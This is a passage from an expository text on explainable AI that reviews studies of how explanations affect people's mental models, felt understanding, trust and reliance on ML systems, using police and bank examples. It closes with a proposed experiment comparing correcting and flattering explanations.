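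So the developers did judge who was right, and they sided with their own system. But their decision affected only the system, because the officers controlled what the managers saw. The officers cut the weekly list from about 28 periods to five and from about 56 locations to two, dropping whatever made no sense to them. Later they had a simple spreadsheet tool built to summarise past crimes, and based their advice on it and their own judgment without telling the managers. The head of the intelligence department thought the managers just needed a clear recommendation and shouldn't have to think about the tools behind it.

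The officers may well have been right about the burglary times. But they preferred their own figures because they could explain them, and being explainable doesn't make figures more accurate. Checking the predictions against later crimes would also be difficult, because a patrol that prevents a burglary makes a correct prediction look wrong, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless.

While the officers were filtering and interpreting the predictions, burglaries in the area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers, who were the end-users, gave much of the credit to the learning algorithm, although Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had nothing to do with it. The managers did not know that there was a disagreement to settle.

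## Do explanations fitted to users' mental models work?

The Dutch police managers were confident in an algorithm whose predictions they never really looked at. A person can also understand a system well and distrust it for that reason. So whether an explanation works depends on which result a researcher measures, such as trust or understanding.

### Four outcomes

An explanation can give people a more accurate mental model of the system, a feeling of understanding, more confidence, or better decisions. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed experiments up to May 2022 and found no agreed set of measures. These are common ones:

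| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate mental model | People predict the system's output for new cases or take a quiz | The representative predicts who will pass |
| Feeling of understanding | People rate how well they understand the system | He says the refusal makes sense to him |
| Confidence | People rate their trust, or researchers count how often they follow the system | He stops asking the analyst to review refusals |
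| Better decisions | Researchers compare people's decisions with the right answers | He argues for borrowers who go on to repay |

Ma separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. A representative with a queue of customers may rely on a score he doesn't trust.

More confidence is an improvement only if it is warranted, meaning it rises and falls with the system's reliability in each case. Researchers therefore count two kinds of error: over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right).

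Suppose, using invented numbers, that the representative judges 100 old loans after seeing the system's recommendation for each. The bank knows how these loans turned out, and the system is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| | Follows it when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 76 + 1 = 77 |
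| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 + 16 = 88 |

Explanation A improves his decisions, but only explanation B helps him tell good recommendations from bad ones. With explanation A, he follows 95 per cent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, and he would have scored 80 by following all of them. Researchers who counted only correct decisions would still call explanation A a success.

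### What the early experiments found

In *Tell me more?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested whether a better mental model helps people get what they want from a system. Sixty-two people used a music recommender over five days, some after a lesson on how it chose songs. People quickly formed sound mental models. Those whose mental models improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction, although they may simply have put in more effort.

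In a smaller study with 17 people, *Too much, too little, or just right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues varied how truthfully the explanations described the recommender and how much of it they covered. Covering more of the system improved people's mental models more than describing it more truthfully did. People found heavily simplified explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. The bank's explanations may have the same problems, because its screen has room for only one reason.

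People may not need to know how a system works if they know when it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers decide whether to accept an AI system's judgments in a simulated factory inspection. The workers did better with the system when its errors followed a simple, consistent rule, because they could learn it. "Be careful with seasonal trades" would be such a rule for the representative, if the ML model's errors follow it.

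*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) showed that a better mental model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from an ML model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

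Michael Chromik and colleagues studied how well people feel they understand an ML model in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave SHAP explanations of single predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online, none with a technical background, and asked them to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

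### Feeling and fact

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, measured both felt and actual understanding. They asked 293 people, most of them students, to imagine using two apps. A weather app would help them decide whether to leave a friend's lemon tree on the balcony overnight, and a sleep app advised them to get up half an hour earlier. One group saw only the forecast and the advice. A second group also read a short text about how each app worked, and a third saw graphs designed to convey the same information. For the weather app, the text gave the forecast's possible error in degrees, and the graph showed a band around the predicted temperature.

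To test actual understanding, Hein and colleagues had people choose the best of four descriptions of each app. People who read the text were right 24 percentage points more often than people with no explanation, and 13 points more often than people with the graphs. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 2, but the reported spread is possible only if the scores are shares of correct answers. The graphs' advantage over no explanation could have been due to chance. People were also more satisfied with the text than with the graphs, the opposite of what Hein and colleagues had expected.

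People who read the text understood the apps significantly better than people with no explanation, but their felt understanding was not significantly higher. Across all participants, felt and actual understanding had a correlation of only 0.13. Satisfaction with the explanation had a correlation of 0.48 with felt understanding but only 0.08 with actual understanding, so a developer learns almost nothing about users' actual understanding by asking whether they are satisfied.

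One question per app is a crude test, and crude tests tend to correlate weakly with other measures. The question was also in words, which may have favored people who had just read a text. But in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) used 12 questions to test how well 149 people understood a system that flags offensive comments, and the correlation was even lower, at 0.014. Trust correlated weakly with felt understanding (0.20) and hardly at all with actual understanding (0.03).

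### Why did a written explanation raise trust?

If trust follows the feeling of understanding, an explanation could raise trust just by being pleasant to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from seven uses of machine learning, such as assessing credit risk and finding faults in circuit boards. Each person saw every chart both alone and with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that had received the image and some background.

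With the explanations, people's agreement that they understood how the ML model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained most. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the rise in trust to the rise in how well people felt they understood the model. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood more, or that a logical-sounding text may have only made them feel they did. The study did not test what anyone had understood, so its data fit both accounts.

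A third possibility is that people were responding to the accuracy gain reported in the text. The language model was instructed to mention any improvements in accuracy, so its text on the circuit boards reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. People who saw only the heat map did not get this information, which is a good reason to trust the system but does not explain how it works. People also spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be chance, so some may hardly have read it.

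The experiment did not compare trust in right predictions with trust in wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted. The same question remains open for the shoppers who preferred MIND-X's written explanations of fake reviews.

### Reading into explanations what they don't contain

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw false conclusions from it. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviews were about a fictional applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit and had a score of 31. The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Using each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt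 him, what would happen if it increased, and how he could reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

The interviewees usually read the information in the explanations correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer they needed, they rarely noticed and made up a rule for finding it. Four of them used a feature's SHAP value to decide how changing that feature would affect Alex's score. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of how important the feature was.

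The bank's representative would make a similar mistake if he told the caterer that a slightly steadier income would lower her score. In the simplified two-feature ML model, it would not, even though SHAP attributed all of her extra risk to her uneven income.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know details that the explanation hides to read it properly. Giving the interviewees more explanations did not reliably help. With all three explanations on one screen, they tended to rely on a favorite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot then answered each question with a suitable explanation, but often did not correct the original mistake. One interviewee who had read about feature importance still preferred to judge it from the curves.

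The researchers then built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It has a written record of what each explanation shows, how it works and what people wrongly conclude from it, including mistakes from the interviews. When someone asks a question that the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. The chatbot fits its explanations to users' mental models by looking for a likely false belief and contradicting it.

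To test it, Xuan and colleagues recruited 316 people online and gave each either SHAP charts or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

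| | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so these results did not come from answering "cannot tell" to everything. With the SHAP chart, for example, they got 80.4 per cent of these questions right, compared with 67.6 per cent for people with only the note. Their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly, so a study that used only those ratings would have missed the improvement.

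Using a chatbot added about six minutes to the session, and some of the gain may come from the extra time and attention. That can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, because their users took almost the same time. No group in the experiment had a chatbot that only supplied other explanations, so the evidence that this isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Participants also took the test immediately afterwards, and none of them had to make a decision about a loan.

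### Should explanations differ by audience?

*The Who in XAI* found that people with and without technical training prefer different explanations. Some researchers want to go further and adapt explanations to each person's age, gender or personality. Nimmo and colleagues tested whether these characteristics matter. Their 149 participants spent 20 minutes checking comments that an ML model had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced the label.

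Only age and openness (curiosity and receptiveness to new ideas) were clearly linked to actual understanding. Scores were 0.055 points lower out of 15 for each extra year of age, or about two points lower for a 40-year gap. More open people also scored lower, but Nimmo and colleagues suspect that their short questionnaire measured openness badly. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in understanding. None of the characteristics reliably predicted trust or how actively people used the system.

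Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first study larger groups such as data scientists, domain experts and auditors. They also argue that a personal profile requires a questionnaire, which is worth filling in only for a system people use repeatedly, and that even a team that knows a user is 60 doesn't know what to change in the explanation.

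However, everyone in the study received the same kind of explanation, so the results don't show who would have done better with a different one. Two groups can score equally when given a list of words even if one would learn more from examples and the other from a paragraph. Testing personalisation requires giving similar people different explanations. Nimmo and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which Takami and colleagues found that explanations fitted to students' personalities worked better than conventional ones in a system that recommends learning material. The participants in Nimmo and colleagues' own study had little experience with AI, none rating it above 6 out of 10, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

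People's knowledge of the task seems to matter more. Ma describes an experiment that compared several types of explanation in two tasks, predicting whether offenders would reoffend and what kind of forest grows on a piece of land. How well each type worked depended heavily on whether people knew something about the subject. In another study Ma cites, people new to AI benefited less from explanations than experts did, but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

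Knowing the task can also be a disadvantage. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, report that James Schaffer and colleagues found explanations more helpful to people less familiar with a task, while people who knew the task well became too ready to accept the system's advice when they saw explanations.

There is less evidence about prior beliefs. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, the graph did worse compared with the text for the weather app than for the sleep app. Hein and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer ideas about weather apps, which the graph may have contradicted. But the weather graph was also harder to read, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. Xuan and colleagues' interviews provide more direct evidence, because the researchers could trace wrong answers to particular assumptions about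 how an explanation works.

For the bank, this suggests adapting explanations to users' beliefs instead of their personalities. If the data scientist knows that the representative thinks a clean payment record is enough for approval, she can predict which refusals will surprise him, while knowing his age would hardly help. Many of his colleagues probably hold the same belief, so one correction could serve all of them without individual profiles.

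### When does a fitted explanation correct a belief?

An explanation can use the representative's belief about clean records in two ways. One version might read: "Her clean payment record is not enough for approval. The system also looks at how much her income varies, and hers varies a lot. A request for $12,000 would have passed." This brings up his belief, shows where the system differs from it, and gives him something to tell the caterer. Xuan and colleagues' results support this approach. So does the learning research they cite, which found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text both rejects it and supplies an alternative.

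The other version might falsely blame her savings, as in the MIND-X example. This flatters the representative's beliefs and misleads him about the system.

Untrue explanations don't always persuade people. Nourani and colleagues tested a system that recognises activities in videos and found that people performed worse and agreed with it less when its explanations were untrue to the ML model than when they were accurate or absent. But people can notice when an explanation doesn't fit a video. The representative would have no similar way to notice that the reason about the caterer's savings is false, because he might have given that reason himself.

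None of these experiments compared a correcting explanation with a flattering one. The bank could randomly assign representatives to receive a correcting explanation, a flattering one, or a plain list of reasons. One language model would write all three versions, at the same length and with the same information about the system's accuracy, so that differences in fluency or reported accuracy could not explain the result. The cases would be old loans where the ML model's prediction conflicts with the representatives' belief, such as those to borrowers with clean records but uneven incomes, or with steady incomes but one missed payment. They would include both loans the ML model got right and loans it got wrong.

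The representatives would rate their understanding, predict the system's decisions for new applicants without seeing any explanation, and then rate their understanding again. Some questions should have "cannot tell" as the right answer. Finally, they would decide which applicants to support.

| Measure | If the explanation corrects | If it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | May not change at first, and survives the test | Rises, then may fall after the test |
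| Predictions where belief and ML model disagree | Improve | Stay wrong |
| Following the system | More often when it is right, less often when it is wrong | More often in both cases |

The flattering explanations would be false, so the bank should use them only on old loans and tell the representatives afterwards.

The last row is the hardest test, because a representative can learn exactly how the system works and still not know when it is wrong. To recognize that the caterer's score may be wrong, he also needs to know that the training data contained few caterers. If he then trusts the score less and phones the analyst, the explanation has worked, even though it would be rated a failure in a survey of trust.
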